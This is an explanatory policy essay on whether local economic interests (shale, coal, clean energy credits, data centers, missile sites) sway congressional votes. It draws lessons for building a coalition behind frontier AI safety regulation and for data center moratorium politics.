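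The same amount of drilling lowered a district's score from the League of Conservation Voters by about 11 points out of 100. When Fedaseyeu and colleagues looked only at how individual members changed over time, the drop was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats who stayed in office became somewhat more conservative across all subjects, but those who moved furthest were no more likely to keep their seats than the others, so members had little to gain from changing their votes.

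Sances and You (2022), in *Voters and Donors*, found that fracking lowered turnout and increased political donations, and that both effects helped Republicans. The industry's gains thus came partly from changes in who voted and who gave money, so they don't prove that the boom persuaded voters.

The shale boom may have affected state law too. *The US Political Economy of Climate Change* (Zacher 2023) reports that states with shale became less likely to adopt strict emission rules for new cars. The evidence that they also required less renewable electricity is weaker.

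### Local emissions and the 2009 climate vote

In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. It would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions and required large polluters to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. The cap would have fallen to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050.

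*Carbon Geography* (Cragg, Zhou and colleagues) compares this vote with the carbon dioxide emitted by each district's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings. Districts whose members voted yes emitted an average of 3.9 tons of carbon per person, and those whose members voted no emitted 7.1. Among members with similar ideology and districts with similar incomes, doubling emissions per person reduced the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points. Moving one standard deviation toward the conservative end of the ideology scale reduced it by 60 points.

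High-emission districts might share some other trait that makes their members vote no. To check, Cragg and colleagues looked at the March 2010 vote on health care, which had nothing to do with carbon, and found no statistically clear link to emissions. But the estimated link was still more than half as large as the one for the climate bill, so the link between emissions and climate votes may reflect more than the cost of carbon limits.

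Members were also less likely to support the bill if factories produced a larger share of their district's emissions, while the share from power plants made no clear difference. The paper suggests that people in factory districts feared for their jobs, whereas utilities could pass the cost on to customers. The bill's sponsors had also offered utilities a great deal, which may be another reason.

### How free permits won coal districts

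President Obama had wanted the government to auction every permit, which would have raised about $80 billion a year. But the Waxman-Markey bill had to pass through the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose members came from high-carbon districts, as the 2009 working paper version of *Carbon Geography* noted. After months of bargaining, the sponsors agreed to give most of the permits away at first, with 43.75 percent of all permits going to electric utilities. Law firms gave different figures for the initial share to be auctioned. Faegre Drinker (2009) put it at about 15 percent, while Jones Day's *House Passes Waxman-Markey Climate Change Bill* (2009) put it at about 30 percent, rising to 70 percent by 2031.

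Suppose a coal-burning utility emits 10 million tons a year and one-ton permits sell for $15. If it had to buy its permits at auction, it would pay $150 million, and its customers would see the cost in their bills. If it gets all its permits free, it avoids that cost but still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell any permit it doesn't use for $15. The sponsors could therefore compensate coal regions without raising the national cap.

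Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the coalfields of southwestern Virginia, negotiated for the coal-state members. Hiskes's *The Carbon Nine Determine Waxman-Markey's Fate* listed him among nine House members at the exact center on climate, any of whom might cast the deciding vote. Boucher said his compromise with Waxman would "preserve coal jobs" and could allow coal production to grow, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Climate Bill Gives Coal a Competitive Future*. Joe Barton of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, accused Democrats of buying votes with permits, Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?* reported.

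The bill passed by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favor. If four supporters had switched sides, it would have failed. Roll Call's *House Narrowly Passes Landmark Climate Bill* (2009) called two deals key to its passage, the one with Boucher and another with Collin Peterson, a Minnesota Democrat who spoke for farm districts. But the concessions also lost some votes. Three Democrats, Peter DeFazio, Pete Stark and Dennis Kucinich, voted no because they considered the bill too weak, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House*.

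The Senate never voted on a version of the bill, and opposition from coal states was not the only reason. Supporters would have needed 60 votes in a chamber where every state has two senators regardless of population. An earlier climate bill had failed in June 2008, when only 48 senators voted to move it forward and 36 voted against. Senators from states with high emissions were more likely to oppose that bill than others of similar ideology. By the summer of 2010 the country was also in a deep recession, which Cragg and colleagues cite as a reason for declining public interest in climate change.

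Boucher lost his seat that November after 28 years in the House. He had won concessions for coal, but his district replaced him with a Republican who opposed the bill altogether. His defeat fits the finding that Democrats in shale districts gained nothing by moving to the right, but this is only one case, from a Republican landslide, so it is weak evidence.

Sponsors of a frontier AI bill could offer free permits only if the bill capped national computing power and the government issued permits under the cap.

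### What made these constituencies strong

Coal was politically influential despite its small national workforce. Fewer than 100,000 Americans mined coal in 2009, about a third of the jobs Lockheed attributes to the F-35. But miners were concentrated in a few regions where other work paid much less, and many of their families had lived there for generations. A miner who loses his job may be unable to sell his house for enough to move, because his neighbors are trying to sell theirs too. A mine closure therefore threatens homeowners, shopkeepers and churches as well as miners.

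People outside the fossil fuel industry also depend on it through public budgets. Taxes and royalties from oil, gas and coal have long paid for much of state government in Alaska and Wyoming, so even a teacher who dislikes the industry has reason to worry about its decline. Zacher suggests that politicians may protect such an industry even without lobbying, because they need its jobs and revenue, but he did not test this explanation.

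Organized groups turn these interests into political pressure. Zacher cites the political scientist Matto Mildenberger, who argues that carbon-intensive businesses and fossil fuel unions both shape climate policy in many countries. Unions have influence with Democrats and businesses with Republicans, so together they can reach both parties. Trade groups also try to win over the public. In Pennsylvania, the Marcellus Shale Coalition began running television and radio advertisements in 2014 to promote fracking.

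The gas industry can change a region's politics without having employed generations of local workers. Large-scale shale drilling in Pennsylvania began only in 2008, and by 2010 the politics of the shale districts had already changed. The industry paid many landowners, and in the state's gas counties, royalties added more to residents' incomes than new jobs did.

AI facilities share only some of these strengths. Data centers employ few permanent workers, and most are too new for local families to have built their lives around them. Developers usually buy land once, from a few owners, and the neighbors get no royalties from AI revenue. Tax revenue is the closest parallel, at least in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, whose budget depends heavily on data centers. The industry also has trade associations, and construction unions benefit from more building, although their members move on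 when a project ends.

Voters may blame a rule for a local economic loss that it did little to cause. Competition from cheap shale gas caused most of coal's decline, yet many people in coal regions blamed environmental rules. If a company abandoned a data center because it had run short of money, residents might blame a new safety law, especially if the company encouraged them to.

### Whether party now explains the votes

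Local industry may explain little about how members vote once party is taken into account. By 2013 House Democrats averaged close to 90 percent on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, while Republicans averaged below 10 percent. A member's party is therefore enough to predict most of these votes, without information about the district's coal, oil or gas. The finding that few members changed their votes during the shale boom supports this objection, as does the willingness of many Republicans in 2025 to cut Inflation Reduction Act credits that benefited their own districts.

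Local industry can help decide which party wins a district, and a study that compares members of the same party will miss that effect, as with defense contracts. Party registration in Pennsylvania fits this. In the counties with the most active fracking, Democratic registrations have fallen by 32 percent since 2000 and Republican ones have risen by 39 percent, according to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Fracking and the Rightward Shift of Working Class Voters*. The pollsters caution that it is hard to link these changes directly to gas without following the same people over time. The shale studies are better evidence because they compare places with and without gas.

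A local industry can change national policy in this way only if the parties disagree about the policy. Cooper and colleagues expect a resource boom to have narrower effects where the parties agree on the environment, because a candidate could then support drilling without bringing a set of other positions into office. The parties are closer to agreement on frontier AI safety than on climate, since the main AI safety bills of 2026 have sponsors from both. An AI boom that helped Republicans win more seats would not necessarily reduce the number of votes for safety regulation, unless the parties divided over it as they have over climate.

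## Why spread investment may create opponents, and what siting fights have stopped

People in a coal town defend an industry that already pays their wages. Residents near a proposed data center have no such wages to lose, and they may first hear of the project through plans for power lines or the sale of a neighbor's farm. Under Olson's argument about small groups, the industry is then at a disadvantage, because the neighbors have the most at stake.

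The harms of data centers also spread differently from the jobs. When an industry divides its jobs among more districts, each district gets fewer, but each data center is still just as noisy for its neighbors. A company that builds in 200 districts instead of 20 affects ten times as many neighborhoods and can offer each only a few permanent jobs. Electricity costs can reach much further than noise. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for every customer in the service region.

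Spotlight PA (2026) reported in June that more than 800 groups in 49 states were working against some 1,500 planned data centers, though it described them as many separate fights, not one movement. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes one of these fights in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people. Planning commission meetings there usually drew an audience of about three, but in September 2025 hundreds came to a meeting on a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred people spoke against it, and their comments lasted until after two in the morning. The township imposed a six-month construction moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Nationally, the energy news outlet Heatmap counted more than 25 projects, worth over $50 billion, that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. About 40 percent of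 the projects that met opposition were canceled.

Opponents like these could help restrain frontier AI by electing politicians who support safety regulation. They could also restrain it directly by blocking the data centers that developers need to train large models. Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics of technology, combines the two. Energy use is not among his top ten worries about AI, but he argues that state and local officials will listen to voters when Congress won't. In his account, local fights slow construction, the delay makes investors doubt the industry's promises, and a fall in AI stocks then weakens the executives who now resist regulation. Karpf calls this a "bankshot", and it could fail at any step. The first step, in which an unwanted data center leads to a politician's defeat, is the easiest to test.

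### Wind turbines in Ontario

In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered generous fixed prices for renewable electricity and took away most of towns' power to refuse wind turbines. Climate policy had broad support across the province, but people in windy rural areas had to live beside the turbines.

The political scientist Leah Stokes treated this as a natural experiment in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016). In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control expose some places to a policy and spare other, similar ones. Towns could no longer turn projects away, so turbines did not go only to places that wanted them. Stokes compared how each precinct's vote changed from one provincial election to the next. In separate estimates, she used wind strength to predict where turbines would go, because wind does not depend on how people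 vote.

The Liberals lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote in affected precincts, and the effect extended about 3 kilometers from the turbines. Voters also punished the level of government responsible for the policy, which suggests they knew whom to blame.

This is good evidence that an unwanted facility creates opponents who vote, but weaker evidence that they would change Congress. Suppose 5,000 voters live within 3 kilometers of a data center, and a tenth of them abandon the incumbent in a House race where perhaps 300,000 people vote. Even if all 500 went to the challenger, the margin would move by only a third of a percentage point. And if Americans assign blame as carefully as Ontarians did, they will punish the county board that approved the building rather than a member of Congress who voted against auditing models.

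Electricity prices may matter more to voters than living near turbines. The Liberals lost their majority in 2011 but regained it in 2014. In 2018 a new Conservative government, elected amid province-wide anger over electricity bills, canceled 758 renewable energy contracts and moved to repeal the act. Rural residents had resented turbines for years by then, but electricity bills affected city voters too.

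### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to use data centers as leverage over AI. On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide, including work already under way. The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its hardware with liquid.

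The halt would end only when Congress passed a law that expressly ended it and that met these conditions, in the same law or in others:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent it from displacing them.
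- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy and create union jobs, and the affected communities can approve or reject them.

The requirement for approval before release is a form of safety regulation, much stricter than the FRONTIER Act's audits and closer to the licenses in Schiff's MONITOR Act.

The bill would also give the industry a strong reason to want a federal AI law, because construction would stay frozen if Congress did nothing, whereas companies can now keep building. The industry would still lobby for the weakest law that met the conditions, or for a repeal of the halt, and no Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws.

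To address the possibility that companies would build abroad, an export clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to block shipments of chips, computers and related equipment for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws that meet all of the bill's conditions, so the clause would at first block these exports to nearly every country. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described the aim as stopping a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

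The bill has little support in Congress. Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China". In late August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor. However, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings.

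Nat Purser, then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill was too broad. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and the bill's power and cooling thresholds would also cover sites that serve ordinary cloud customers. She called the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argued that tying so many problems together made Congress less likely to solve any of them.

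The AI Now Institute lists the Sanders bill as a strong example in its toolkit for data center opponents, but it argues for a national halt on different grounds. It wants a time-limited pause so that states, towns and utility commissions can write rules on matters such as electricity and water. Such a pause could end with strict data center rules everywhere and no new duty on frontier model developers. The toolkit also offers wording to keep federal law from overriding stricter state and local rules for data centers.

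### Whether AI safety groups should join data center opponents

On March 21, 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in American history. A zoning meeting in Howell Township had drawn a bigger crowd. The few people who fear catastrophes from frontier AI have an obvious reason to ally with data center opponents, who are numerous and come from both parties.

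Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the safety community raised the alarm before it had built a coalition able to turn public anxiety into political action. On the left, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the local protests as the diverse working-class coalition that socialists have long wanted. A reader who replied to Purser argued, more practically, that a bill like Sanders's introduces people who worry about water or jobs to the idea of catastrophic risk, and that they may listen because the bill also addresses their own concerns.

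Some data center opponents have begun to talk about AI itself. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, first called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Most people dismissed the idea "out of hand" at the time, its policy director Mitch Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, 2026). By June 2026, more than 520 organizations had signed the group's letter to Congress (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The passage of the letter that the group published is mostly about energy, water and prices, with one sentence on lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. None of the signers it named is an AI safety group. In November, however, Jones and a colleague criticized AI itself in an article published under the group's name, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced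 AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026). They warned that the advance of AI at companies such as Anthropic threatened the economy, democracy and the planet.

Safety groups have mostly kept their distance from construction bans. The clearest refusal comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI able to outsmart and outcompete all of humanity. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, explain why the group opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone:

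- Companies could put the money into better algorithms. Training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally, and an equivalent model now costs about $73.
- Existing data centers could run more and more capable models as algorithms improve, without a single new building.
- Companies could build in other countries, and China could continue whatever American companies did.

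Leahy and Alfour instead want an international agreement with inspections and limits that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Their objections are strong against a ban on buildings alone but weaker against the Sanders bill, which would also restrict exports of American chips and require approval of new models, though it would not bind China.

Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, has treated the bill as a useful threat. He also runs Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic has backed with $20 million. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House was taking a risk by offering only limited regulation, because if that failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". Carson can benefit from this pressure without endorsing a moratorium. His allies and Sanders's have also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina House primary in March,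 a political committee that Carson led backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI but disputes much of the criticism of data centers, sets out the fullest case against an alliance. He worries that if one candidate wants to ban data centers and another wants strict rules for frontier models, voters will see the first as tougher on AI companies, even if the ban leaves the most dangerous models untouched. A politician who wins a moratorium has also "done something about AI", so the next proposal may look unnecessary. He adds that many popular claims about data centers and water are wrong, and that people who ask the public to believe in unprecedented risks need to avoid repeating false statistics.

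The security expert Bruce Schneier supports the local fights but shares part of this concern. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier (2026) suspects that AI companies may be counting on their opponents to focus on buildings, since the companies can tolerate losing a significant fraction of their proposals. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) likewise describes blocking construction as a tempting shortcut and calls for democratic oversight of AI development.

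An alliance could also weaken bipartisan support for safety regulation. Purser warned that a halt led by progressives might make AI safety a "left" issue just when it needs Republican votes, though she thought it might also push Republicans to think harder about AI. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expects any broad movement to fall for simplistic proposals. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of human extinction was "alienating" to some people on the labor left, who tend to think that companies exaggerate what AI can do.

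Safety groups do work with unlikely partners on AI itself. The signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, include ControlAI and PauseAI as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Concern about AI seems a sounder basis for an alliance than opposition to data centers, because these partners are at least asking for restraints on AI.

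Opposition to preemption could also unite data center opponents, who want to protect local power, with most safety groups, who want to protect state AI laws. But Congress could easily divide them with a bill like the White House framework, which leaves zoning alone. A group that cares only about the data center itself would lose nothing under such a bill.

### The Sentinel missile defense

Scientists worried about a national danger once joined forces with suburban residents worried about a construction site. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop a small missile attack from China. The Army planned to put many of the system's bases near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Congress had long favored missile defense, and in mid-1968 only about a third of senators voted to delay funding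 for Sentinel.

Residents near the proposed bases were much less supportive. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, told suburban audiences what an accident with a nuclear warhead might do. Many scientists opposed Sentinel mainly because they expected it to fail against a serious attack and to speed up the arms race. The residents simply didn't want warheads next door. In January 1969, more than a thousand people came to an Army meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, a suburb of Boston.

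The new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended construction in February. In March President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same missiles and radars to protect American missile silos, starting in North Dakota and Montana. Few people lived near those sites, and the suburban protests faded.

The argument in Washington continued. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the vice president cast a further vote against the amendment. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield of Montana, was one of Safeguard's leading critics, even though his state was due to get one of the first bases. The protests had made senators examine a program that they used to approve without much thought. The Vietnam War had also made Congress more suspicious of the Pentagon, and Democrats found it easier to oppose a missile system once a Republican president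 was proposing it.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The two countries cut the limit to one site each in 1974. The United States finished only the North Dakota base and shut it down in 1976.

The siting fights contributed to the treaty indirectly, by making a large system around American cities politically unlikely, so Nixon gave up little by agreeing to limits. But the treaty also needed Soviet consent, and both governments had learned that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. President Johnson had urged the Soviets to negotiate in June 1967, before the Army had announced any sites. Nixon insisted that he needed Safeguard to trade in the negotiations. If he was right, the protesters and their Senate allies helped the treaty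 most by weakening the program without ending it.

### The MX missile in Utah and Nevada

The MX was a large missile with ten nuclear warheads. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Utah and Nevada. The Air Force would move the missiles around so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack.

Both states were conservative and used to military bases, but the plan would have taken over a vast area. Ranchers feared for their scarce water, and the Western Shoshone claimed much of the land. In May 1981 the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, by far the largest in Utah, came out against the plan. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, one of President Reagan's closest friends, also opposed it.

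Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981. He gave a military reason, that the Soviets could build warheads as fast as the United States could build shelters. Laxalt's objections and the church's surely made the decision easier, but nobody can say whether Reagan would have kept the plan without them. He kept the missile itself, but Congress refused to fund his next plan, to pack the missiles close together in Wyoming. Starting in 1986, the Air Force put 50 of them in existing silos in that state, which had hosted nuclear missiles since the 1960s.

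The MX therefore survived, at a quarter of the number Carter had planned. Congress set the limit of 50 in 1985, when many members doubted the value of an expensive missile in silos the Soviets could already target. The residents of Utah and Nevada had not campaigned for that limit. But the shelters had been the main answer to the charge that the MX was vulnerable, and without them its supporters found the missile much harder to justify.

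The new arrangement also made each missile easier to destroy than it would have been in the desert. Masley sees a comparable danger for AI. Training a frontier model now takes one of a few enormous campuses, which a government can find and inspect. If local opposition pushed companies to spread their computing across smaller buildings, regulators would have a harder time finding where anyone was training a dangerous model.

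### Relocation and delay

Sentinel and the MX both ended up where fewer people objected, and a data center developer can move much more easily than the Air Force could. Understanding AI reports that a developer that gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north in Stokes County. One reader disputed the comparison because the first site covered 120 acres and the second 1,800. The AI Now Institute describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. In *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, the institute acknowledges that city and county moratoriums may push projects into areas with weaker protections.

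Countries have the same problem. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but Purser notes that construction continued elsewhere in the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

Relocation matters even more for frontier AI than for data centers in general. Masley estimates that developers train their frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local fight that has blocked one. Most of the data centers that residents block would have run finished models for users, so stopping them makes AI slower and more expensive to use without making the next model safer. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Even that estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked projects elsewhere.

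Defenders of siting fights reply that a program can shrink when opposition forces it to move. Safeguard never grew into a national system, and the Air Force got 50 MX missiles instead of 200. A data center that opens a year late in another county costs its owner a year of revenue, and the owner may also have to pay for land it can't use. Training new models requires the same chips as serving customers, so a shortage of data centers could force a company to delay a new model, although it could just as well ration customers' use.

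The industry's behavior suggests that siting fights do hurt it. In October 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task was to stop states from blocking data centers, as Cawley (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. Masley argues that companies mostly ignore local opposition and go elsewhere, but companies that could always move easily would have less reason to lobby against state bans. Still, canceled projects are a small share of the total. The $50 billion that Heatmap counted for 2025 is about a fifteenth of the $750 billion that Schneier gives for American spending on data centers, though the two figures may not cover the same period.

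Only a national halt with export controls would remove most of the places blocked projects could move to, and Masley makes an exception for such a policy, which he thinks might be good AI governance. The missile programs are a weaker precedent here because their opponents did not need to stop them everywhere at once. A president and Congress controlled the whole budget and could cut it after the local protests had ended. A Congress that has lost faith in the AI industry can't cut off its private funding that way, so it has to pass a law.

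Relocation may also change which members of Congress have data centers in their districts. When one county rejects a proposal, the project can provoke new opposition in the next, which helps those who want restraint. But the projects that survive will tend to end up in places that want them. Purser expects that if Democratic states and towns copied the Sanders bill, developers would move to more conservative and loosely regulated communities. Members who represent those communities would then have payrolls and tax revenue to protect, while the districts that fought hardest would have no data center.

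## Why party may outweigh local investment, and the repeal of clean energy credits

Landowners, construction workers and angry neighbors influence safety regulation only if their member of Congress votes as they wish. But members also depend on their party, and most voters now choose candidates mainly by party. If party determines most votes in Congress, national law depends little on which districts have data centers or how people there feel about them.

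Political scientists call voting nationalized when people choose candidates for every office based on their view of the national parties. Daniel Hopkins found in *The Increasingly United States* (2018) that votes for governor had come to match votes for president much more closely than they did a few decades earlier. Where voters behave this way, a member of Congress gains or loses few votes when a local factory opens or closes.

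Research on local economies supports this. In *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reviewed several studies. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Christopher Warshaw, using county data from 1969 to 2018, found that a large rise in local wage growth (one standard deviation) added only a quarter to half a percentage point to the vote share of the president's party. Douglas Kriner and Andrew Reeves found that an 80 percent increase in federal spending in a county added just over half a point. Gains that small matter only in very close races, which most House members don't face.

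The Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate law, is an unusually direct test of whether local investment can outweigh party, because its designers counted on that investment to protect it from a future Republican Congress.

### The plan to win over Republican districts

Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without any Republican votes. The act offered tax credits to companies that generate clean electricity or make products such as batteries and solar panels. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, put the estimated cost of its main credits at $198 billion over ten years. Unlike the carbon cap that the House passed in 2009, the act imposed few direct costs, so coal and oil regions had less reason to oppose it.

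The designers were relying on policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or enemies who affect later policy. A company would build a battery plant to earn the credit, and workers and suppliers would come to depend on the plant. The local member of Congress would then hesitate to end the credit, even if she was a Republican who had opposed the law.

*Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 85 percent of the clean energy investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts. Another count, of private projects announced by September 2024, puts those districts' share of the investment at 78 percent. In February 2025, an analyst at the consulting firm Capstone told Semafor that she expected most of the credits to survive because they benefited those districts.

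### How the expected rebels voted

A month earlier, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), two researchers at the University of Oxford, had tried to identify the Republicans who would resist repeal. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, they scored each House Republican on the clean energy investment in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's record with the League of Conservation Voters. They listed 32 who might vote against a large-scale repeal, including 14 who had signed a letter in August 2024 asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the credits. Republicans had a majority of three seats or fewer, so a few defectors could have stopped a repeal. But Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might pressure even the signers into voting for repeal.

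Their data also contained a sign that investment alone would not lead Republicans to break with their party. Of the 25 Republican districts with the most clean energy investment, only two had a member who signed the 2024 letter. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district led the list with $12.8 billion, did not sign. According to an analysis in Newsday, 12 of the 18 original signers came from competitive districts, and two had no clean energy factory planned in theirs. Some signers may have cared more about looking moderate than about protecting a plant.

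In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a second letter, which asked the chair of the tax-writing committee to make any changes "in a targeted and pragmatic fashion". Eighteen of the 21 were on the Oxford list. None of them promised in the letter to vote against a repeal. Buddy Carter of Georgia often praised a $7.6 billion Hyundai vehicle and battery plant in his district, but when asked how far he would go to defend the credits, he said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

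Republican leaders put the repeal into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also contained President Trump's tax cuts, Medicaid cuts, border funding and, in the House version, a freeze on state AI laws. The House passed it on May 22 by 215 to 214, and passed the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214. Ballotpedia (2025) and *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy bill* (Hutzler and Peller, 2025) name every Republican who broke with the party, so readers can check how the expected rebels voted.

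| Group | May 22 | July 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 members on the Oxford list | 31 yes, 1 absent | 31 yes, 1 no |
| 21 signers of the March letter | 20 yes, 1 absent | 21 yes |

The absent member was Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had led the 2024 letter. He had intended to vote yes, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. The one who voted no in July, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, objected mainly to the Senate's deeper cuts to Medicaid. Mihan and Fankhauser had found no clean energy investment in his district. The other Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, cited the deficit.

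In May, any one member on the two lists who voted yes could have defeated the bill by voting no. Fourteen of the signers had repeated their support for the credits a week earlier. Republicans also represented 18 of the 20 districts that had gained most from clean energy investment, Grist reported, and all 18 voted yes.

The members who cast these votes may still have cared about local projects. They had to accept or reject the president's whole domestic agenda at once, and some might have opposed a separate bill to end the credits. Some also won concessions. Party leaders kept the credits for biofuels, and members from high-tax states such as New York got the House bill to raise the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000. That deduction is also a local interest, but it gave constituents an immediate benefit, and a Republican could claim credit for it without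 defending a Democratic law.

Local investment was related to what members asked for, though not to how they voted. Inside Climate News reported that 38 House Republicans had signed a letter demanding full repeal, and only 10 of them had projects in their districts that the act had helped fund. Chip Roy of Texas, who led the fight against the credits, represented a district with less than a dollar of announced investment per person, compared with $85.50 in the Virginia district of Jen Kiggans, who wanted to keep them. After the May vote, Kiggans and 12 colleagues asked the Senate to "substantially and strategically" improve the energy provisions, according to E&E News' *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*. CSIS judged that the final law still amounted to a nearly full repeal for wind and solar power.

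### What Republicans had to fear

Carter's district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs connected to the act, almost fifteen times the 300-job threshold in the earlier illustration. He explained his vote by saying that Georgians had voted overwhelmingly for Trump's agenda. In a district as Republican as his, a member is much more likely to lose to another Republican in a primary than to a Democrat in November. The number of jobs needed to make a member vote against the party therefore depends on how harshly the party would punish that vote.

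Republicans who opposed the bill risked a primary challenge backed by Trump. He attacked Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the bill because of its Medicaid provisions, and threatened to support a primary challenger. One day after coming out against the bill, Tillis announced that he would not run again, as Swenson (2025) reported in *Republican Sen. Thom Tillis won't run in 2026 after opposing Trump's bill*. Massie, who voted no in both May and July, lost his May 2026 primary to Ed Gallrein, a challenger Trump had chosen, by 55 percent to 45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Massie's Kentucky Loss Extends Trump Purge of Republican Critics* (2026).

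The Associated Press (2026) noted that Massie had also pushed for the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files and criticized the war in Iran, so the tax bill alone probably didn't cost him his seat. But a member deciding how to vote in 2025 only had to believe that a primary challenge was likely. Punishment for ending a tax credit was much less certain, because a battery plant might close two years later and the company might blame weak demand.

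Every House member who could face a competitive race in 2026 stayed with their party in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vulnerable House Members Arm Midterm Rivals With Trump Bill Votes* (2025). Fear of a primary doesn't fully explain why the Republicans among them did so, since they had the most reason to fear losing swing voters to Democrats. But swing voters would punish them for a lost factory only if they knew that the credits had helped to bring it.

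### Why voters did not credit the law

Gazmararian and colleagues tested whether people knew, using three national online surveys with 5,026 respondents in 2024. They measured how far each person lived from the nearest new clean energy project and compared people in the same state, adjusting for differences such as income and party.

People did notice the projects. The fifth of respondents who lived nearest were about 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than those farthest away to say that their community had a new one. But they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible for such investment. The surveys rule out an effect larger than about 7 points, though they could have missed a small one. According to DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, 49 percent of respondents credited their governor and 41 percent credited Biden. The question was about investment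 in "your state", which may have favored governors.

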